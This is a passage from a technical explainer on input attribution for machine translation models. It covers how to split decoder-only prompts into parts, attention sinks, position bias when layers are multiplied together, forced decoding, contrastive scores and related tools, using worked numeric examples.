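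## What changes when the model has only a decoder?

A decoder-only model takes in the source and the target prefix as one sequence. Attention weights on source words and on earlier output words are therefore shares of the same total, unlike in a standard encoder-decoder. But the analyst has to decide where the source starts and ends, and the source's share of the total can depend heavily on that choice.

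For an encoder-decoder, the *attribute_target* option in the Inseq library controls whether Inseq scores the target prefix as well as the source. The option has no effect on a decoder-only model, where Inseq scores everything before the predicted token and has no separate source sequence. Inseq's documentation calls all of this text the prefix, including the prompt. To get a source share, the analyst has to find the source's tokens and add up their scores.

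The option can also mislead users of encoder-decoders. When it is off, Inseq's default scaling makes the source scores alone add up to 1, so the source share is 1 at every step, regardless of the model's behavior.

### Dividing the prompt into parts

A prompt usually contains more than the source. Before computing attribution shares, the analyst has to assign each token to a part of the prompt, and several of these assignments are debatable.

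| Prompt part | What the analyst has to decide |
|---|---|
| Instruction, such as "Translate from German to English" | Whether it counts as source, although it contains nothing to translate |
| Chat template, the markers that open and close each turn | Whether it is a separate part or stays out of the total |
| Examples of the task | Whether each example is one part, or its source and its translation are two |
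| Source | Whether labels such as "German:" and line breaks belong to it |
| Target prefix | Whether reasoning that the model wrote before its answer is a separate part |
| Special tokens, such as the begin-of-sequence marker | Whether to keep them apart, drop them or merge them with a neighbouring part |

A decoder-only model predicts its first output token from the vector at the last prompt token, which is often part of a label such as "English:" or of the marker that opens the model's turn. Residual connections carry that token's information through every layer, so it may get a high attribution score for the first output token. An analyst who counts it as part of the source will then overstate the source's share.

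The analyst also has to choose between adding and averaging the scores within a part. Suppose a source of 30 tokens has a total score of 0.3 and an instruction of 10 tokens has a total of 0.2. The source has the higher total, but the instruction has the higher average, at 0.02 per token against 0.01. A source share has to be computed from totals, because averages don't add up to one. But totals favour long parts, so they can't show which part has the most influential words.

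Encoder-decoders don't avoid all of these choices. Flan-T5's encoder, for example, takes in the instruction along with the source, but the target prefix is always separate.

### What a source state contains

In a decoder-only model, the causal mask hides later positions from each token, so a source token's state can contain information only from that token and the ones before it. In the sentence "She sat on the bank and fished", an encoder's state for "bank" can include information from "fished", which indicates a river bank. A decoder-only model computes its state for "bank" without access to "fished", so it has to combine information from the two words at a later position.

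In a decoder-only model, the source states can contain information from the instruction and the examples, because these usually come first. The states at prefix positions can also contain information from the source. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, note more generally that from the second layer on, a token attends to states that earlier layers have already mixed, not to raw inputs.

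Attribution to hidden states can therefore give a very different split from attribution to input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any mixing. Suppose that the last layer takes 0.2 of its output from instruction states, 0.3 from source states and 0.5 from prefix states. Suppose also that earlier layers have mixed the states in these proportions:

| State | From instruction | From source | From prefix |
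|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction state | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source state | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Prefix state | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The source embeddings then get 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.43, the instruction embeddings get 0.47, and the prefix embeddings get 0.10. A researcher who stopped at the hidden states would attribute half of the prediction to the prefix, although most of the information in those prefix states came from elsewhere.

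Both answers are valid. The scores for hidden states show where the information was held when the model made the prediction, and the scores for embeddings show which input tokens it came from. A source share has to be calculated from the scores for embeddings.

### Attention sinks

In many decoder-only models, a large part of the attention goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how much of the last token's attention went to the first token in 4,096-token texts. Averaged over 256 texts, the share was often above half in every layer except the bottom two.

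Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted an attention head (one of the parallel attention operations within a layer) as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama-2 7B, 92% of heads met this condition, and 90% still did when the input was random tokens.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8 on the Llama 3.1 models. The share of heads above it rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. At least 63% of all attention in the largest model must therefore go to the first token on average.

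A sink of this size can determine the source share. Suppose the first token has a score of 0.5, the source 0.3 and the target prefix 0.2.

| Treatment of the first token | Source share | Prefix share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept apart | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dropped before rescaling | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Counted as source | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Dropping the sink token preserves the ratio of source to prefix, which is 1.5 to 1 in the first two rows. Counting it as source changes the ratio to 4 to 1. But dropping the token and rescaling can hide a fall in the source's score. If the sink's score rises to 0.8 at the next step and the source and prefix fall to 0.12 and 0.08, the rescaled source share is still 0.6, even though the source's score has fallen by more than half.

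The sink works much like the end-of-sentence marker in Ferrando and colleagues' encoder-decoders. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B were much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe attending to it as an approximate "no-op" that leaves the other tokens' vectors almost unchanged. Methods that account for value vectors should therefore give the sink a much smaller score than raw attention does.

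*BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that take in images as well as text, cites recent work arguing that the attention sink holds global information that shapes the output. In a causal model, however, attention never updates the first token's vector with information from other tokens, since no token comes before it (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). If the first token is always the same begin-of-sequence marker, its vectors are the same in every prompt. They may well influence the output, but they can't carry information about a particular source. In an encoder, an end-of-sentence marker can carry such information because it draws on the whole sentence.

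This is a good reason to keep the marker apart from the source and not to judge the marker's importance by deleting it. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place, then removed it at test time. The average prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, and the sink disappeared. Leave-one-out would give the marker a very high score because the model can't function normally without it.

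Some models have no such marker at the start. When Barbero and colleagues trained models without a fixed one, a somewhat weaker sink still formed on whatever token came first. That token could be the first word of the instruction or the source, and dropping it would also discard any real contribution it makes. In either case, it seems best to report the first token's score separately so that readers can compute the other versions.

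### A translation prompt with five examples

Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, divided the prompts of decoder-only translation models into parts and used ALTI, the method that scores each layer's contributions by distance and multiplies the layers together. Their main models were Llama-2 7B, a general-purpose model, and Tower 7B, a version of Llama-2 trained further on text in several languages. A third of that text was parallel data (sentences paired with their translations). They also tested TowerInstruct, a version of Tower trained to follow instructions, and Tower-Mono, whose additional training text included no parallel data.

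The test sentences came from WMT22, a standard translation benchmark, and covered translation from German and Russian into English and from English into each. Each prompt contained five example sentences, each followed by its translation, and then the sentence to translate. The examples were relevant to that sentence, but the researchers shuffled them so that the most relevant didn't always come first. ALTI needs a lot of memory, so they excluded cases where the prompt and output together exceeded 400 tokens. This left between 1,017 and 1,174 cases for each translation direction.

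For each output token, Zaranis and colleagues added up the scores within each part, then averaged these totals over the output. In Tower, the source text contributed most at every stage of the translation. The five examples came next, and each contributed more than the one after it in the prompt. This ranking was stable except for the target prefix, whose contribution grew as the translation got longer. The source's contribution fell near the end.

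The prefix's contribution grew partly because it is a sum of scores, and a prefix of 20 tokens has more scores to add than a prefix of two. But the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the contribution grew much more steeply from English into German than from German into English.

Within each example, the source contributed more than its translation in all the models and language directions. But the source always came before the translation, so an effect of order would produce the same pattern. Testing a prompt that gave each translation first could show whether the difference comes from the order or from the source itself.

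Token counts may also affect the comparison between directions. From German into English, every example's source ranked above every example's translation. From English into German, sources and translations alternated, starting with the first example's source, then its translation, then the second example's source. Llama-2's training text is mostly English, and tokenisers fitted to mostly English text tend to split German into more pieces. German text would then get a higher total in both directions, which would widen the gap between source and translation when German is the source and narrow it when English is.

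The effect of position was strongest for the first example. In Llama-2 and Tower-Mono, neither of which had additional training on parallel data, the first example contributed the most of the five in over 95% of the German-to-English cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. The models trained on parallel data showed the effect slightly less often, and the examples as a whole contributed less in those models. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that Tower has less need to learn the task from the prompt.

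### Does the method favour early positions?

ALTI multiplies together one matrix per layer, and in a causal model this multiplication alone can favour early tokens. When the calculation traces a score back through the layers, the score can stay at its position or move to an earlier one, but never to a later one, so a score that reaches the first token stays there.

Two tokens are enough to show the effect. The first can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0). Suppose that the second divides its attention equally, which gives the row (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the matrix by itself gives:

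$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^4 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.94 & 0.06 \end{pmatrix}$$

After two layers, the second token's output has 0.75 of its weight on the first token, and after four layers it has 0.94, even though no layer gives the first token more attention weight than the second.

Wu and colleagues prove the general result for networks made only of attention layers, under mild conditions on the size of the weights. As the number of layers grows, each token's cumulative weight converges on the first token, regardless of the text's content. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so some weight always moves towards the start.

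Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, gives an exact formula for long texts when attention is uniform, as it roughly is before training. Let $x$ be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After $H$ layers without residual connections, the density of influence on the last token is:

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

Integrating the formula shows that the first tenth of the text gets 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two, and 80% with four.

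Real models have residual connections, which keep part of each token's information at that token's position and so weaken the drift. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of a layer's output that comes from attention, with the rest coming from the residual. In the two-token example, the first token's share after four layers is 0.94 when $\lambda = 1$, 0.68 when $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0.19 when $\lambda = 0.1$. The result depends so much on $\lambda$ that an attribution method has to measure it well.

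Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, compared three ways of setting this fraction. They used gradients to measure each input token's influence on the next prediction in ten pretrained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They then calculated how far the predicted weight would have to move on average, as a share of the text's length, to match the measured influence.

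Ignoring the residual gave a mean distance of 0.62, and fixing its weight at one half, as attention rollout does, gave 0.60. Measuring $\lambda$ separately for each layer reduced the distance to 0.09. The measured profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end of the text than in the middle.

ALTI also measures the residual instead of setting it to a fixed value, so these results are fairly reassuring. They suggest that early tokens have more influence in many models, and that a product of layers can capture this reasonably well. But Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged profiles over general text, mostly in passages of 256 tokens. They didn't test whether ALTI ranks five translation examples correctly.

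Zaranis and colleagues themselves provide the strongest evidence against a purely mechanical explanation. They placed a task description, "Translate the following text from" one language to another, before the examples. The description contributed much less than the examples, though it should have contributed the most if early position were enough. The examples still ranked in order of position. Any contribution from a begin-of-sequence marker can't easily explain the first example's lead either, because the description separated the two.

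The control is imperfect because the scores are totals and the description is only a short sentence. Average scores per token would have been fairer. Still, a bias strong enough to put 80% of the weight on the first tenth of a prompt should have been visible even in a short description.

Two other comparisons suggest that what the model has learned also matters. Llama-2 and Tower have the same architecture and causal mask, so the mask can't explain why the first examples had less influence on Tower. Zaranis and colleagues also replaced the last example with the test sentence and its correct translation, so that the model only had to copy. This greatly reduced the effect of position, especially in Tower and TowerInstruct. In the models not trained on parallel data, the first example was still the most influential more often than chance would predict. The researchers think it provides cues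 about the language pair and the expected format.

That seems plausible, but all five examples provide those cues. In a causal model, the states of later examples can include information from the first, so a product of layers may attribute to the first example something the others could have supplied alone. Deleting the first example and checking whether the translation changes would help settle this. Until then, it is probably best to treat the position effect as a real tendency of these models, though the method may exaggerate its size.

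### Newer models and a different method

Zaranis and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters that derive from Llama-2. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP, the variant of LRP for transformers, to newer and mostly larger models. They used three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, and three of Qwen 3, from 8 billion to 32 billion. The models had to write an optimisation algorithm in Python. They were given a task description, a short instruction on strategy (either to refine the existing algorithm or to create a new one) and the code of an existing algorithm.

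The example code had a higher average relevance per token than the task description in all six models, even though the description came first in the prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, the code scored 1.02 thousandths of the total, the description 0.51 and the strategy instruction 2.53. The description scored higher than the strategy instruction in three of the six models, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the code and the strategy instruction consistently had the strongest influence.

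The opening part didn't dominate, just as it didn't in the control with the translation prompt. But the comparison with Zaranis and colleagues is loose, because the task, attribution method and way of combining scores all differ.

The study can't provide a source share in any case. Huang and colleagues computed relevance over the full context, then kept only the scores of prompt tokens, excluding special tokens and the chat template. They took the absolute values of these scores and scaled them to add up to one. This is sensible for comparing parts of the prompt, but it removes the target prefix from the total. If the prompt's real share fell from 0.9 at the start of the program to 0.4 near the end, the published scores would still add up to one in both places.

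### Comparing shares across architectures

If the source share is 60% in an encoder-decoder and 30% in a decoder-only model, we can't conclude that the second relies less on its source, partly because a long prompt divides the total attribution among more tokens. Suppose that every input token has the same score. In an encoder-decoder with 20 source tokens and 20 prefix tokens, the source share is 50%. Adding 200 tokens of examples, as in a decoder-only prompt, lowers it to 8%.

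Dividing the source score by the sum of the source and prefix scores corrects for this, and gives 50% in both cases, but it doesn't correct for the different effects of depth in the two architectures. Wu and colleagues also analyse a mask under which the first $K$ tokens can all attend to one another, much as source tokens do in an encoder. The weight then converges on those $K$ tokens as a group instead of on the first one. In an encoder-decoder, multiplying contributions through more layers similarly tends to move weight from the prefix to the source as a whole. In a decoder-only model, it moves weight towards the start of the prompt, which is usually an instruction or an example. With enough layers, the same kind of calculation would therefore raise the source share in an encoder-decoder and lower it in a decoder-only model.

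A difference between an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model could come from their training data as well as their architecture. Llama-2 and Tower, for example, share an architecture but give different weight to their examples.

Changes within each model are easier to compare. Zaranis and colleagues point out that the prefix's contribution grows and the source's contribution falls late, as Voita and colleagues found in encoder-decoders. To compare the size of the source's contribution, a researcher could make the same change to the source in both models, keep the target prefix fixed, and measure how much the probability of the same next word falls. That drop means the same thing in both architectures, and measuring it doesn't require deciding how to assign the first token's contribution.

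## How does forced decoding attribute a text the model did not write?

Forced decoding means running a model over a supplied text token by token instead of letting it choose the tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including the supplied one, however unlikely. An attribution method can then explain the supplied token's probability. A researcher can use this to ask which English words support *haar* ("her") in a correct Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job", even though M2M-100 produced *zijn* ("his").

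Sarti and colleagues explain that Inseq attributes a model's own output by first generating all of it, then going back through it to attribute each token. When the user supplies a text, Inseq skips generation and attributes each token of that text.

### The procedure

1. Split the text into tokens with the model's own tokeniser, and add the markers that the model expects in an output, such as M2M-100's language code and an end marker.
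2. At step $t$, give the model the source and the first $t-1$ supplied tokens as the target prefix.
3. Choose a score for the supplied token $y_t$, such as its probability.
4. Attribute that score to the source tokens and the prefix tokens.
5. Add $y_t$ to the prefix, whatever the model would have chosen, and repeat. At the end, put the columns of scores side by side to form the matrix.

The first step, tokenising the supplied text, can go wrong without any visible error. A tokeniser could split most words in several ways, and the model has learned to predict one of them. In a decoder-only model, a stray space between the prompt and the supplied text can change the first token and lower its probability. Leaving out the end marker does less harm, but the analyst can't then analyse why the text stops where it does.

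The prefix affects the prediction even when the analyst doesn't score the prefix. With *attribute_target* turned off, Inseq's code still passes it to the decoder.

### One forward pass for every step

A model generating text needs a separate forward pass, or run from input to output, for each token, because each prediction depends on the tokens already generated. When the text is supplied, all its tokens are available in advance, so the decoder can compute the probabilities for every step in one forward pass. The causal mask ensures that each prediction still depends only on the source and the tokens before it.

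One forced-decoding run scores every output token, so perturbation methods need far fewer runs. The "Hello world" sentence from the Inseq documentation has 13 source tokens and 12 output tokens. Measuring how deleting each source token affects each output token takes 14 runs, one with the full source and 13 with a token missing. It would take 168 if each output token needed its own set of runs. Measuring the effect of deleting each prefix token as well takes 11 more runs, one for each output token except the last.

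Gradient methods save less computation. The 12 output tokens can share one forward pass, but each needs its own backward pass, because a backward pass, which computes the gradients, starts from a single number. Adding up the tokens' scores first would reduce this to one backward pass, but would produce a single row for the whole text instead of a matrix.

### Forcing an opening or scoring a span

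Inseq can also force only the opening of an output and let the model continue from there. If a researcher forces all of *De leerkracht verliest haar baan*, where *leerkracht* is a gender-neutral word for a teacher, the scores show which inputs influenced *haar*, given the words before it. If the researcher forces only *De leerkracht verliest*, the continuation shows which pronoun the model would choose.

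To study only one word, the analyst can set start and end positions and attribute just that span. For a one-token pronoun in a 40-token translation, a gradient method then needs one backward pass instead of 40. The tokens before the span stay in the prefix and can still receive scores.

### Which score should the method explain?

The simplest choice is the logit of the supplied token, but a logit can rise without making the token more likely. The gradient of the log-probability shows the difference:

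$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_w p_w \nabla z_w$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, $p_w$ is its probability, and $y$ is the supplied token. The last term is the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. An input gets credit only to the extent that it raises the logit of $y$ by more than this average.

Converting logits to probabilities can change attribution scores, although Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* suggests that it doesn't. For example, in a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, a source token might add 3 to both logits, and a prefix token might add 1 to the logit of the supplied token only. The source share is then 75% if the analyst explains the supplied token's logit, but zero if the analyst explains its probability, because raising both logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

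The choice between probability and log-probability matters less for plain gradients. The gradient of $p_y$ is $p_y$ times the gradient of $\log p_y$. The factor $p_y$ is the same for every input at a given step, so it cancels when the scores are scaled to add up to one.

For deletion methods, probability and log-probability can give opposite rankings. Suppose deleting a word lowers the probability of one supplied token from 0.9 to 0.8, and deleting a word at another step lowers the probability of that step's token from 0.001 to 0.0001. The first drop is over 100 times larger in probability, but the second is about 20 times larger in log-probability (2.3 against 0.12). Supplied texts often contain tokens that the model finds unlikely, and a probability score would make almost every input look unimportant for them. Log-probability seems the better default, although it can heavily weight changes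 between two tiny probabilities.

### Why this word and not that one?

The model's score for a word combines many reasons for choosing it. In an example from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input gives the highest attribution to "from", the word just before the prediction. This makes sense because "from" needs a verb ending in "-ing" after it. But the attribution doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking", which fit the grammar equally well.

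Yin and Neubig therefore use contrastive attribution and call the alternative word the foil. The word "dog" becomes important when the foil is "crying", and "stop" becomes important when the foil is "walking".

They apply this to gradient norms, gradient × input and deletion. For deletion (they replace the token's vector with zeros), the contrastive score of input $i$ is:

$$S_i = \big(z_t(x) - z_t(x_{-i})\big) - \big(z_f(x) - z_f(x_{-i})\big)$$

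In this formula, $t$ is the predicted word and $f$ is the foil. A positive score means the input contributed more to the predicted word than to the foil. The gradient versions start from the gradient of $z_t - z_f$.

If both words follow the same prefix, the difference between their logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so raising all logits by the same amount doesn't change it. The difference between their probabilities, however, also changes when a third word becomes more likely. Inseq offers both versions, and according to a comment in its code, Yin and Neubig originally used logits.

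#### Evidence for contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig tested the method on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar decoder-only model. They used 12 sets from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In the pair "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", for example, the important word is "Katherine". Contrastive scores identified such words better overall than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The improvement was usually larger when the important word was further from the prediction.

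This is good evidence that contrastive scores identify the words a grammatical rule depends on, but weaker evidence that they identify the words the model used, since a model can get the grammar right from other cues.

In a second test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. Using the contrastive version of deletion instead of the ordinary one raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. Yin and Neubig report that these gains of about 1.5 percentage points are statistically significant, but they are small. The students found contrastive deletion useful for 65% of examples, compared with 47% for ordinary deletion.

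#### The effect on the source share

A contrast removes any influence that an input has equally on both words, which can greatly change the split between source and prefix. Suppose that "her" adds 1 to the logit of *zijn* and 2 to the logit of *haar*, *leraar* adds 1 to *zijn* only, and *verliest* adds 3 to both. For *zijn* alone, the source share is 1 out of 5, or 20%. For *zijn* against *haar*, *verliest* cancels out. "Her" and *leraar* score −1 and +1, so the source share is 50% if the analyst uses absolute values.

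Both results describe the same model at the same step. A source share for a contrast can't be compared with one for a single word or with one for a contrast that uses a different foil.

The foil also has to be a token that the model could choose at that point. In an example from Inseq's documentation, a tokeniser could split "helpless" into "hel" and "pless", and "helpful" into "hel", "pf" and "ul". The two words share their first token, so the model chooses between them only at the second.

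### Scores that ignore the forced word

Attention weights and ALTI+ scores don't depend on the token forced at the current step. After *De leraar verliest*, they are the same whether the next supplied word is *zijn* or *haar*, because both measures describe what happens before the model turns its last decoder state into a logit for each word. The supplied word affects them only from the next step, when it is part of the prefix.

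These methods can therefore estimate how much of the decoder's state came from "her", but not whether "her" favoured *haar* over *zijn*. Gradients, leave-one-out and LRP can each start from the score of a particular word, but a gradient norm has no sign, so it can't show which word "her" favoured either.

### Replacing *leraar* with *leerkracht*

To test whether the masculine *leraar* had led M2M-100 to write *zijn*, Sarti and colleagues replaced the noun with *leerkracht* and compared the scores. Inseq subtracts the original scores from the altered ones, so a positive number means a higher score after the swap. The table shows the changes for the three words after the noun.

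| Input word | Side | verliest | haar | baan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | source | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| teacher | source | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| loses | source | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| her | source | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| job | source | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| De | prefix | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| leraar → leerkracht | prefix | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| verliest | prefix | | −0.03 | 0.00 |
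| haar | prefix | | | 0.00 |
| **Change in probability** | | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The probability of *haar* rises by 0.20, and the score of the noun rises by 0.18. Sarti and colleagues conclude that the noun in the prefix became more important for the correct pronoun. The score of "her" falls by 0.10. In total, the scores of the source words fall by 0.15, and those of the prefix words rise by 0.16. The correct pronoun became more likely even though its source share fell, so a lower source share doesn't necessarily mean a worse translation.

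The noun's gain may not be entirely due to gender, because its score also rises by 0.09 for *verliest*, which has no gender. *Leerkracht* may get higher scores than *leraar* in general, perhaps because it is less expected. The scores also can't show whether *leerkracht* pushed the model towards *haar* or only stopped pushing it towards *zijn*. Trying *lerares*, the feminine noun, would help separate these effects.

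The swap doesn't show that M2M-100 would have written *haar* either. The original table marks only the noun as changed, so presumably both texts contained *haar* and the 0.20 is the difference in its probability after the two nouns. After *leraar*, the model gave *zijn* a probability of 0.65, which leaves at most 0.35 for *haar*. Adding 0.20 gives *haar* at most 0.55 after *leerkracht*, so *zijn* may still have been more likely. Letting the model continue from *De leerkracht verliest* would show which pronoun it writes.

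*Leerkracht* was an unlikely choice, with a probability of about 0.05 compared with 0.28 for *leraar*. Sarti and colleagues warn that forced decoding has limits when the supplied text differs a lot from what the model would naturally write.

### Comparing two attributions is not a contrast

The *leerkracht* table shows one set of scores subtracted from another. Yin and Neubig subtract one prediction from the other and then attribute the difference. The order affects the result when the scores are unsigned lengths.

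Suppose a model can begin a sentence only with "he" or "she". Anything that makes "he" more likely makes "she" less likely by the same amount, so the two probabilities have opposite gradients of equal length. Subtracting the lengths gives zero for every input word, even the one that determined the choice. The gradient of the difference between the probabilities is twice as long as either gradient, so a contrastive score picks out that input word.

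This may help explain a puzzling result in the Turkish experiment. For each occupation, Sarti and colleagues forced the translation to begin with "She" and then with "He", and compared the difference in probability with the percentage of women in that occupation. The rank correlation was −0.44, which fits the expectation that "he" has a smaller advantage in occupations with more women. But the difference in the occupation word's score was almost uncorrelated with that percentage for both plain gradients and gradient × input.

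The difference in the pronoun's score did correlate weakly, at 0.23 for gradients and 0.22 for gradient × input. It would be odd if a gender-neutral pronoun mattered more to this bias than the occupation. The subtraction may have hidden the occupation's influence, although the experiment doesn't test this.

### Aligning texts of different lengths

Two matrices must have the same shape to be subtracted, and a small edit can change the number of tokens. Inseq's *Comparing Attributions with PairAggregator* compares two French translations, which begin *Le gérant* ("the manager", masculine) and *La gérante* (feminine). The model's tokeniser splits *gérante* into *gérant* and *e*, so the feminine translation has an extra token. The analyst merges the two pieces, both where they receive scores and where they are being predicted.

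By default, Inseq keeps the value furthest from zero when it merges pieces. For example, it merges 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 into −0.7. This discards the other values, so the total changes.

The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. Inseq's tutorial on attribution targets also recommends multiplying the pieces' differences in probability, but this doesn't give the difference between the two words' probabilities. If one word's pieces have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the other's have 0.2 and 0.5, the words have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, a difference of 0.30. Multiplying the differences for each piece gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Multiplying two negative differences would give a positive result.

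For longer edits, the analyst needs to match the words of the two texts. The 2024 version of Inseq accepts a list of matched positions or finds them with LaBSE, a model that represents text from many languages as vectors (Sarti and colleagues). Inserted words may have no counterpart, and the analyst should probably leave them out rather than match them with the nearest word.

Alignment also doesn't solve the problem that two texts have different prefixes after their first difference. In the documentation's example, a model translates "I said hi to the manager" into Italian as *Ho salutato il manager*, with the masculine article, and the alternative is *Ho salutato la manager*. The prefixes are the same up to the article, so the contrast explains a real choice between two words. The probability of *il* is 0.70 higher than the probability of *la*, and the most important source word is "manager".

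At the next step, both texts contain *manager*, which follows *il* in one and *la* in the other. The score now measures how much the article changed the probability of the same word, so it no longer explains a choice between words. In this example, the difference is close to zero.

### Attributing a whole response

Sometimes a reader wants one score per input for an entire answer. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The leave-one-out score of input $i$ for the whole response is therefore the sum of its scores for each token:

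$$A_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_t \big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x_{-i}, y_{<t})\big]$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the supplied tokens before step $t$. Forced decoding is essential here because the model might otherwise write a different response after the deletion, and the probability of that response would be unrelated to the original response.

A few tokens can make up most of the total. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of a name from 0.5 to 0.0005, that one token adds 6.9 to the score. Thirty other tokens that each add 0.05 contribute only 1.5. This extra weight is often useful, since the name may be the fact the sentence supplied. An average of source shares would give all 31 tokens the same weight.

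A whole-response score has no target-side part, because every output token belongs to the outcome being scored. An analyst can restore the split between source and target by scoring only the last sentence of the response and treating the earlier ones as the prefix. Holding that prefix fixed hides the part of the source's influence that passes through the earlier sentences.

#### ContextCite

Leave-one-out can miss information that appears twice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, address this by deleting many random subsets of the context, usually whole sentences. Each time, they force the original response and record its log-odds. They then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

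A simplified example with log-probabilities and no penalty shows the advantage. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the response has a log-probability of −1 if at least one is present and −5 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero. If all four combinations are equally common, the average log-probability is −1 when the first sentence is present and −3 when it is absent. The same is true of the second sentence, so each gets a weight of 2.

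The method still uses a linear model to describe effects that may not be linear. In the example, the weights predict a drop of 2 when one sentence is missing, but the actual drop is zero.

#### Replacing a token instead of deleting it

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion. They compare the response's probability under the actual prompt with its average probability when the token at one position could have been anything that fits there:

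$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_v B_i(v)\, p(y \mid x_{i \to v})}$$

In this formula, $x_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $i$ replaced by $v$, and $B_i(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position given the rest of the prompt. A decoder-only model predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't provide $B_i(v)$ directly. Shilpika and colleagues compute it with Bayes' rule. For each replacement $v$, they multiply the probability of $v$ given the preceding tokens by the probability of the later prompt tokens given $v$ and the tokens before it, then divide by the sum of these products over all replacements.

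Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response is "Paris". The response has a probability of 0.9 with "France" in the prompt and 0.01 with any other country in its place. If "France" has a probability of 0.2 at its position, the average probability of the response is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188, and the score is $\log(0.9/0.188)$, or about 1.6.

If an earlier sentence makes "France" 99% predictable, the score falls to about 0.01, even though replacing the word with "Spain" would still change the answer. The original token is one of the terms in the sum, so its score cannot exceed $-\log B_i(x_i)$. A low score can therefore mean the token added little to what the rest of the prompt already implied, so it doesn't show that the model ignored the token.

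Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with up to about 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. Tokens with scores near zero usually had few plausible replacements, except in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. They interpret the exceptions as a sign that these two older models learned their training data less well. That may be right, but the usual pattern follows partly from the scoring formula, which can't give a highly predictable token a high score.

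A negative score means that the response would be more likely with a typical replacement. In one prompt, a short text about the Cassini space probe began with the label "Passage:", and the label's second piece, "age", had a negative score in Llama 3.2 1B. The model preferred "entence", as in "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. This change tested the score against a new response, but only in one case.

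The exact calculation takes a lot of compute because the sum includes every token in the vocabulary. Each position in a GPT-2 prompt has about 50,000 possible replacements.

### What researchers use forced decoding for

Forced decoding of a human reference translation shows where the model gave the translator's word a low probability and which inputs influenced that probability. When a person has edited a text, the analyst can force the text before and after the correction and attribute only the changed word. Inseq can read supplied outputs from a dataset field, so this works for whole test sets as well as single sentences.

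Minimal pairs, which differ in one word, can test facts as well as grammar. Sarti and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 1,000 factual statements, each with a correct and a wrong ending, such as "Paris" and "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They attributed the difference in probability between the two endings to the model's layers instead of its input tokens. The results closely matched those of an earlier study that altered the model's internal states and measured the effects. Attribution needed only one forward and one backward pass, but it doesn't offer the same evidence of cause and effect.

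Forced decoding gives two models the same target prefix, so a researcher can compare how a change to the source affects the same word in each. If the tokenisers differ, the researcher first has to add up the log-probabilities of each word's pieces. PECoRe, a method for tracing words to surrounding sentences, similarly compares one model's predictions with and without those sentences.

### What access is needed

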